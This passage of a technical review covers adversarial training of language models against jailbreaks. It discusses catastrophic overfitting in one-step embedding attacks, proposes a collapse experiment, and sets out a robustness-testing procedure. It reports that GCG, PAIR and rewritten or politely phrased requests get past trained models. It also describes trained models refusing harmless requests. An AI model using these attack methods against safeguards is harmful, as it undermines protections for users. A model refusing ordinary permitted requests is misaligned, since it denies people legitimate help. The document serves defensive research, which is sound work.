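Their main comparison changes the size of the perturbation as well as the type of budget. They trained a large residual network on CIFAR-10, and it collapsed with a per-pixel budget of 8/255 but stayed stable with a Euclidean budget of 32/255. FGSM at 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, while 32/255 is about 0.125. The perturbations in the run that collapsed were about 14 times as long, which could explain the difference by itself.

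Mehouachi and Jabari suggest that the risk is greatest when a few entries dominate the gradient. They estimate the effective number of entries in a gradient g as

$$\left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2 ,$$

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. For the three-pixel gradient (0.5, −0.02, 0.1), this gives about 1.5. A step that follows only the signs changes all three pixels equally, although the loss depends mainly on one.

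This concern also applies to CAPO, because its attack uses the signs of the gradient even though its budget is Euclidean. The attack step used with BERT followed the gradient itself, so the good results with BERT may not hold for one-step CAPO.

### Do short runs and small updates protect the model?

The CAPO run lasted 360 updates and Fu and Wang's lasted 60, both fewer than the 391 in one epoch on CIFAR-10. Image classifiers at the usual budget typically collapse after thousands of updates. Xhonneux and colleagues also capped the size of the weight gradients and used a cosine learning-rate schedule. Wong and colleagues found that the learning-rate schedule and the number of epochs affect the risk of collapse in image classifiers.

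However, counting updates may overstate the protection, because a pretrained chat model can change its behavior quickly. For example, GCG's success had fallen after 360 updates, by which point an image classifier that starts from random weights has learned very little. A better comparison would track how much training has changed the model's outputs or the shape of its loss.

Most of these methods also train only LoRA adapters, which restrict each change to a layer's weights to a limited number of directions. This could help if large weight changes cause the collapse. *ZeroGrad* (2021) describes large weight updates as damaging to robustness but leaves the reason to future work. However, an adapter can still change the weights a great deal along each direction. Restricting the number of directions may not prevent a collapse either, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a single filter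 was enough to make a small image network highly non-linear.

Some methods also don't use small adapters. Fu and Wang gave the adapter on the embedding layer 1,024 directions, and the ordinary latent adversarial training in He, Lin and colleagues' comparison updated all the model's weights. If small updates protect one-step training from catastrophic overfitting, its success with CAPO would be weak evidence that it works in these settings.

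CAPO's loss changes the weights less as the model approaches the target, which could limit the drift that precedes a collapse. But if the one-step attack stopped working, the model could easily reach the target on the perturbed requests, and the training loss would be misleadingly low.

### A shortcut in refusal training

Refusal training also creates a risk that has no close parallel in image classification. CAT perturbs only harmful requests, and the correct response to all of them is the same refusal, so the model could learn to refuse whenever it detects a perturbation, without getting better at recognizing harmful requests.

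He, Li and colleagues found that collapsed image classifiers could infer a label from the FGSM perturbation. A language model trained with CAT would have an easier task, because the presence of a perturbation would be enough to indicate the correct response. The same shortcut exists in multi-step training, but one-step perturbations may be more predictable and so easier to recognize.

No experiment has shown that language models learn this shortcut, but it is easy to test. A researcher could apply the training attack to harmless requests that the model normally answers. If the model refused them under the attack but still answered them when random noise of the same length was added instead, it would probably be reacting to the attack's perturbation.

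### The missing experiment

An experiment on collapse should change the conditions that may have prevented it in the CAPO run. Gemma-2B is a natural model to start with because one-step and ten-step results already exist for it.

| What to vary | Values | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack steps | 1, 2 and 10 | ten-step runs show what is achievable at each budget |
| Budget, relative to the average embedding | 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3 | larger budgets make overshooting more likely |
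| Trained weights | LoRA adapters, all weights | tests whether adapters protect the model |
| Random seeds | 3 per setting | a collapse may occur in only some runs |

Each of the 54 runs should last 9,000 updates, 25 times as long as the original. Regular checkpoints would show the effect of run length, so shorter runs would be unnecessary. The learning rate should stay constant after a brief warm-up, because a rate that falls towards zero could prevent a late collapse. The step sizes should let every attack reach the edge of the budget.

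Xhonneux and colleagues measured 3.2 seconds per ten-step update on a model with seven billion parameters. At that speed, the whole set of runs would take about 230 GPU-hours if time scales with the number of passes. Training all the weights would take longer, while using the smaller Gemma-2B would take less time. Xhonneux and colleagues' original project used at least 1,904 GPU-hours.

The training data would need to grow too. The original run went through its harmful requests 20 times, so a run 25 times as long would repeat each one 500 times. With so much repetition, a one-step model could lose robustness through robust overfitting alone. A larger dataset would reduce this problem, and testing on both training requests and new ones would help identify it, since a collapsed model should fail on both.

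Every 50 updates, the program should record the following on a fixed set of 64 requests, half of them from the training data:

- **The loss under the training attack and under a 50-step embedding attack** with the same budget. A growing gap between them is the most direct sign of collapse.
- **Gradient alignment**, with the random noise added to the embeddings.
- **The cosine between the one-step and 50-step perturbations**, which fell before PGD accuracy did in Pan's image run.
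- **The loss at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the one-step perturbation**, to find any peak that the full step misses.
- **The refusal rate on harmless requests under the training attack**, to detect the shortcut.

The 50-step attack would add 6,400 passes to the 19,200 that one-step CAPO uses over 50 updates, increasing computation by about a third. Checking much less often would save little and could miss the start of a collapse, since the steep fall in robustness in Pan's run took only 75 updates.

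The strong attack must stay within the training budget, because an unlimited one would defeat both healthy and collapsed models. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a 500-step embedding attack that almost always succeeded against every defence until the researchers restricted it. They allowed changes to only some entries of each embedding, such as 112 of 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B, and ignored gradient entries below a threshold. For the collapse experiment, limiting the perturbation to the training budget would be simpler and match what the model had trained against.

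At a few checkpoints, the researchers should also run GCG on the 320 HarmBench test requests that Ciosek and colleagues used, to see whether a failure on embeddings also makes the model vulnerable to real text. That many requests is enough to detect a difference of ten points.

The ten-step runs are needed to interpret the results. If the 50-step attack suddenly succeeds against the one-step model while the ten-step model at the same budget stays robust, the one-step model has collapsed. If both models lose robustness, the budget may be too large or the training too long. If the one-step model is consistently a little less robust, the attack used to train it is probably just weaker.

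A similar experiment with latent attacks could use the Pythia-1.4B film-review classifier of He, Lin and colleagues, which they already trained against such attacks, so a one-step version would need only a few changes. Each review has a known label, so researchers could measure success without judging whether an answer is harmful. Researchers should also log the size of the hidden activations, in case training enlarges them and so weakens the attack.

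If none of the 18 one-step runs on Gemma collapsed, the average collapse rate across the tested settings would probably be below about 15%. Three stable seeds are weak evidence about any single setting, so anyone planning to rely on one would need to run it with many more seeds.

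## Testing whether a language model's robustness is real

Even if the experiment just described found no collapse, the model might still answer a reworded harmful request. A low attack success rate can be misleading for two reasons, and each needs its own test.

### Weak searches and missing changes

A search failure happens when the training attack misses damaging perturbations within its own budget, and catastrophic overfitting is the extreme case. A coverage failure happens when the attack searches its budget thoroughly, but real attackers make changes outside it, such as rewriting the whole request.

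Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, divide the error in much the same way. In simplified notation,

$$R_{\text{all}} - L_{\text{found}} = (R_{\text{all}} - R_{\text{train}}) + (R_{\text{train}} - L_{\text{found}}).$$

L_found is the average loss at the perturbations that the training attack found, and R_train is the average worst-case loss on the same training prompts. R_all is the average worst-case loss over all the prompts people might send. Suppose L_found is 0.2 and R_all is 2.0. If R_train is 0.3, a better search could raise the loss found on the training prompts by only 0.1, so nearly all of the gap between L_found and R_all is a coverage failure. If R_train is 1.8, most of the gap arises because the attack didn't find the worst perturbations of the training prompts.

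Hu and colleagues think existing methods already search well and that their weakness is coverage, because trained models still answer some harmful requests when they are put in the past tense or in another language. This view may be right for multi-step training, but it is untested for single-step training. They use a second model to write many new versions of each harmful request, then run an embedding attack on those versions. They prove that training this way approximates R_all to within 2Mη, where M is the largest possible loss and η measures how far the generated prompts differ from real ones. Nobody can measure η for real language, so the guarantee has little practical use.

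| Test | Search failure | Coverage failure |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding attack without a limit | Reveals only severe gradient masking | Misses it |
| Many-step embedding attack within the training budget | Reveals it | Misses it |
| GCG, which may add a suffix | May miss it | Reveals part of it |
| Attacks that may rewrite the request | May miss it | Reveals it |

### What embedding attacks can tell you

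Xhonneux and colleagues attacked their models' embeddings without limiting the size of the perturbation, and the loss on the harmful answers fell to zero for every model they reported. The attack would probably have stalled if misleading gradients had been protecting a model, so the result is evidence against gradient masking. They did not report this result for the one-step model.

If an unlimited attack fails, something is wrong with the gradients, but its success doesn't rule out collapse. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) ran an unlimited embedding attack on Llama-2-7B-chat. It made the model begin a harmful answer to every request, after an average of only 8.8 forward–backward passes. A collapsed model would probably break just as easily, since PGD usually defeats collapsed image classifiers.

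Xhonneux and colleagues also ran the attack within the training budget, and the adversarially trained models resisted it better than the original models did. Attacking within the training budget is the right kind of test for a search failure. The test attack should use many more steps than the training attack, because a large difference between their results is the sign of such a failure.

The 0.99 correlation between embedding-attack loss and GCG loss from the previous section would be useful if it held generally, because embedding attacks are much faster than GCG. But it probably rests on only four models. With four data points, the two-sided p-value is exactly 1 − |r|, so the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies an r of 0.9925, which rounds to 0.99. The same correlation would give a p-value of about 0.08 with three models and about 0.001 with five. With four models, an approximate 95% confidence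 interval for the correlation runs from 0.68 to almost 1. All the models were also versions of Gemma trained with CAPO.

Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*. They tested 33 models, including several trained with CAT or CAPO, on 300 harmful requests. Six kinds of attack produced 727 prompts per request, and a request counted as broken if any prompt succeeded. The success rate of embedding attacks had a linear correlation of 0.87 with the share of requests broken. The full set of attacks took about 29 minutes per request on one graphics card, while an embedding attack took about five seconds.

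Sending the harmful requests unaltered ranked the models even better, with a rank correlation of 0.94. These quick tests are useful for choosing which checkpoint to examine further, but they can't certify a particular model. Sending unaltered requests doesn't involve searching the embedding space, so it can't reveal a search failure, and one collapsed model among 33 would hardly change the correlation.

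### Robust to suffixes but not to rewriting

Xhonneux and colleagues' results vary greatly by attack. GCG can only add a suffix to the request, AutoDAN can change the text around it, and PAIR can rewrite the whole prompt using another language model that receives the target's replies. The table shows attack success rates on 40 harmful requests.

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
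| Mistral-7B | None | 87.5% | 65.0% | 90.0% |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 17.5% | 0.0% | 77.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini | None | 25.0% | 12.5% | 40.0% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 5.0% | 2.5% | 40.0% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | None | 75.0% | 60.0% | 87.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 5.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.0% |

CAT made Mistral-7B far more robust to suffix attacks but barely changed its resistance to PAIR. PAIR's success rate fell from 90% to 77.5%, a difference of only five requests, which could be chance. The trained models also held up better under embedding attacks within the budget, so the remaining weakness to PAIR looks like a coverage failure.

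Such a failure is unsurprising because adversarial training limits how far inputs can be perturbed. For Mistral-7B, each token's embedding may move by at most a twentieth of the average embedding norm, and the number of tokens stays the same. A rewritten request has different tokens, and usually a different number of them, so adding attack steps can't bring it within these limits.

Token-based training can also leave a model open to attacks it wasn't trained on. R2D2 trains against GCG and resists it completely, yet PAIR, which rewrites the prompt, succeeded on 60% of requests according to the results table (the text says 40%). CAPO, which trains on embedding attacks, reduced all three attack success rates for Phi-3-Mini to zero. Robustness from embedding training can therefore carry over to rewritten prompts, but a low GCG score is not evidence that it has.

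Xhonneux and colleagues found that their own models and the R2D2 model often refused commands but answered the same requests when these were phrased politely. For example, R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but agreed to tell one when asked nicely. Polite phrasing also worked for harmful requests. The harmful requests used in training are mostly commands, so the models had partly learned to refuse based on sentence style.

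Robustness figures that leave out rewriting attacks are weak evidence of how a model handles a reworded request. The average attack success rates that Zhang and colleagues report for WARDEN, for example, cover unaltered requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, but not PAIR, which rewords the request.

Embedding training may also add nothing to ordinary training on attack texts. *SecPO* (2026) tested this for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model processes. Six versions of embedding training on Llama-3.1-8B left attack success rates between 2.2% and 7.0%, compared with 1.8% for training on fixed attack texts. These results alone don't show whether poor search or poor coverage was responsible. Testing a stronger attack on the same embeddings would help distinguish between these explanations.

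### Training on rewritten prompts as well

*MixAT* (2025) addresses the coverage problem by combining paraphrases with embedding attacks. By default, half of the training batches use persuasive paraphrases of the harmful requests and half use the original wording. The program then searches for an embedding perturbation δ around whichever prompt x′ it has chosen:

$$x' + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon .$$

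The variant DualAT uses the same two ingredients but never applies both to one prompt. The table shows results for Zephyr-7B. A request counts towards "any attack" if at least one of seven tests succeeds, the same worst-case rule that AutoAttack uses for images. The last column shows how many of 250 harmless requests the model answered. The requests come from XSTest, which tests for excessive refusal.

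| Training | GCG | PAIR | Paraphrases | Any attack | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 97.5% | 87.5% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| CAT | 5.0% | 42.5% | 40.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Paraphrases only | 55.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| DualAT | 10.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG | 2.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

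A model trained only on paraphrases resisted rewriting but remained vulnerable to suffixes, the opposite of CAT. Testing either model with only the attack it resists would have made it look robust. MixAT performed well against both kinds of attack and also resisted PAIR, which was not used in its training. Adding GCG to the training helped further, but made training take about eight times as long.

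The attacks also have to be updated as the model changes during training. Computing them all in advance on the model before adversarial training roughly doubled the "any attack" rate, from 12.5% to 25% for Zephyr-7B and from 25% to 52.5% for Llama-3-8B.

Some of these gains are less impressive because the models also refuse too many harmless requests. On Qwen2.5-32B, MixAT reduced the "any attack" rate from 100% to 7.5%, but the model then answered only 47.2% of the harmless XSTest requests. One version of WARDEN brought Llama-3-8B's attack success rate to 0%, but Zhang and colleagues found that the model refused 35% of harmless requests, including very simple ones.

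Standard knowledge tests can miss this because they often leave out the chat template, the formatting that marks a prompt as part of a conversation. Xhonneux and colleagues added the template to 5,700 questions from MMLU. The original Zephyr-7B refused none of them, while the CAT version refused 217 and the R2D2 version 308.

### Forty requests and one seed are not enough

*MixAT* includes three runs of PAIR against the same CAT-trained Zephyr-7B, with success rates of 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0%. Because the model was the same, the differences came from randomness in the attack and its scoring. A single run could therefore have given very different estimates of the model's robustness.

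The average of these runs, 21.7%, estimates how often one attempt succeeds. An attacker can try repeatedly, so the share of requests broken in at least one run, here at least 42.5%, matters more for security.

The number of requests also affects the measured success rate. When the test set grew from 40 requests to the full 240, PAIR's success rate against CAT fell from 42.5% to 20.8%, and the combined attack success rate against MixAT, excluding GCG, rose from 0% to 6.7%. *MixAT* concludes that 40 requests are a good substitute for the full set, but with no successes in 40 attempts, the true rate could be as high as 7.2% at the 95% confidence level.

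Results also vary between training runs. Three MixAT models trained with different seeds all had an "any attack" rate of 12.5%, but they answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of the harmless requests.

### Counting the attacker's computation

Researchers usually report attack success rates for a fixed number of attempts, but one GCG step takes far more computation than one paraphrase. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) plots the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded against the computation the attacker has used. It estimates a forward pass as 2NL operations for a model with N parameters and L tokens, which is 0.8 trillion operations for four billion parameters and 100 tokens. A GCG step in its setup takes the equivalent of 131 such passes, or about 105 trillion operations, before the model generates an answer.

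They applied this to Qwen3-4B and a version with extra safety training on natural-language attacks. The template attack in the table may change only how the prompt presents the request. Each rate is the average over ten seeds after ten attack steps.

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | With safety training |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 36% | 67% |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% |
| Templates | 86% | 83% |

Safety training made the model more resistant to rewriting but less resistant to suffixes, so testing with one type of attack cannot replace testing with the other. The curves, unlike the final rates, show that under PAIR the original model was more robust at low computation and the safety-trained model overtook it only later.

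Such curves could also help expose a search failure in an adversarially trained model. If the success rate is still rising when the test ends, the test has not found the model's limit. Ten steps of GCG is a short attack (*MixAT* used 500), so the low success rates here may be due more to the small number of steps than to the models' robustness.

The paper's absolute compute figures also look doubtful. By its formula, one pass through the judge model takes about 30 trillion operations, but the paper reports a total of only 8.2 trillion for breaking half of the requests on its smallest model. The comparisons between success rates don't depend on these figures.

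Adaptive attacks, which respond to the target's answers, are still the main problem for much stronger models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests. It reports that fixed ways of disguising a request had almost stopped working, while repeated adaptive attacks caused most of the remaining failures.

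### Who decides whether an attack succeeded?

An image classifier is either right or wrong, but someone has to judge whether a language model's answer is harmful. Researchers usually leave this to another model. Two kinds of error affect the result. Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags. Together they give

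$$\text{true success rate} = \text{reported rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}} .$$

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) found that a dedicated safety classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so attack success rates measured with it are somewhat too high. Three general chat models had a precision of 0.81 to 0.94 but a recall of only 0.06 to 0.65. With a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3, a reported success rate of 10% would mean a true rate of 30%.

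Adding one refusal sentence before a harmful answer changed the chat models' verdicts in 39% to 88% of cases. This is especially concerning for adversarial training, which often teaches models to begin with the same refusal. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a model looks safe in ordinary tests if it always opens with a refusal, even if it can't correct itself once a harmful answer has begun.

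False alarms can be just as serious. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful and found that only 1,437 (22%) were. (The paper reports 78%, apparently because two percentages were swapped.) Four other judges did little better than guessing on a balanced sample of these answers. But people labelled only flagged answers, so we can't tell from this data how many harmful ones the first judge missed. The sample also included no adversarially trained models.

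Running more attacks produces more false successes. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, 100 independent attempts on a request will produce at least one false success 87% of the time. A panel of judges helps if their mistakes are unrelated, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which nearly all the judges gave the same wrong verdict.

A judge's precision also depends on how robust the model is. Suppose a judge flags 95% of harmful answers and 3% of harmless ones. If half of all answers are harmful, 97% of its flags are correct, but this falls to 39% if only 2% of answers are harmful. Precision measured on an undefended model therefore can't be used to correct the results of a robust one.

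### A testing procedure

Language models do not yet have a fixed set of attacks that serves as a standard test, as AutoAttack does for image classifiers. The tests below start with the fastest and the easiest to interpret.

1. **Attack the space used in training.** Keep the training budget, but use at least 50 steps and ten random starts, and count a request as broken if any start succeeds. For latent training, perturb the same layers. Compare the loss with the loss under the training attack, and with a multi-step model trained at the same budget. A large gap that appears only in the one-step model indicates a search failure. Then remove the limit: if the attack still can't lower the loss, suspect gradient masking. Hu and colleagues set no budget during training and limit only the number of steps, so for a model like theirs the tester has to choose a budget first.

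2. **Run discrete attacks on the model itself.** Continue until the success rate levels off, and record the computation. Stored prompts from another model are too weak for this. In *MixAT*, PAIR prompts written for the undefended Zephyr-7B broke 15% of requests on a CAT-trained version, compared with 55% when PAIR attacked that version directly.

3. **Rewrite the requests.** Include an adaptive attack such as PAIR, along with simple changes of politeness, tense and language that don't appear in the training data. Also test whether the model recovers when its answer has already begun badly. If the model passed the test in step 1 but fails here, more attack steps during training are unlikely to help. It needs more varied training prompts.

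4. **Measure refusals of harmless requests**, with the chat template switched on. Use some requests that resemble the harmful ones in wording, and apply the training attack to others to check for the shortcut described in the previous section. A model that refuses these requests may owe its low attack success rate to refusing too much.

5. **Repeat with several seeds.** Vary the training seed and the attack seed separately, since they answer different questions. Report the worst training run as well as the average, and the share of requests broken by any attack run. Use a few hundred requests if possible.

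A person should check some of the answers at every step that uses an automatic judge. A robust model produces few apparent attack successes, so a person can often read them all. It is also worth reading 100 randomly chosen answers that the judge did not flag. If none is harmful, then probably no more than about 3% of the answers the judge passes are harmful.
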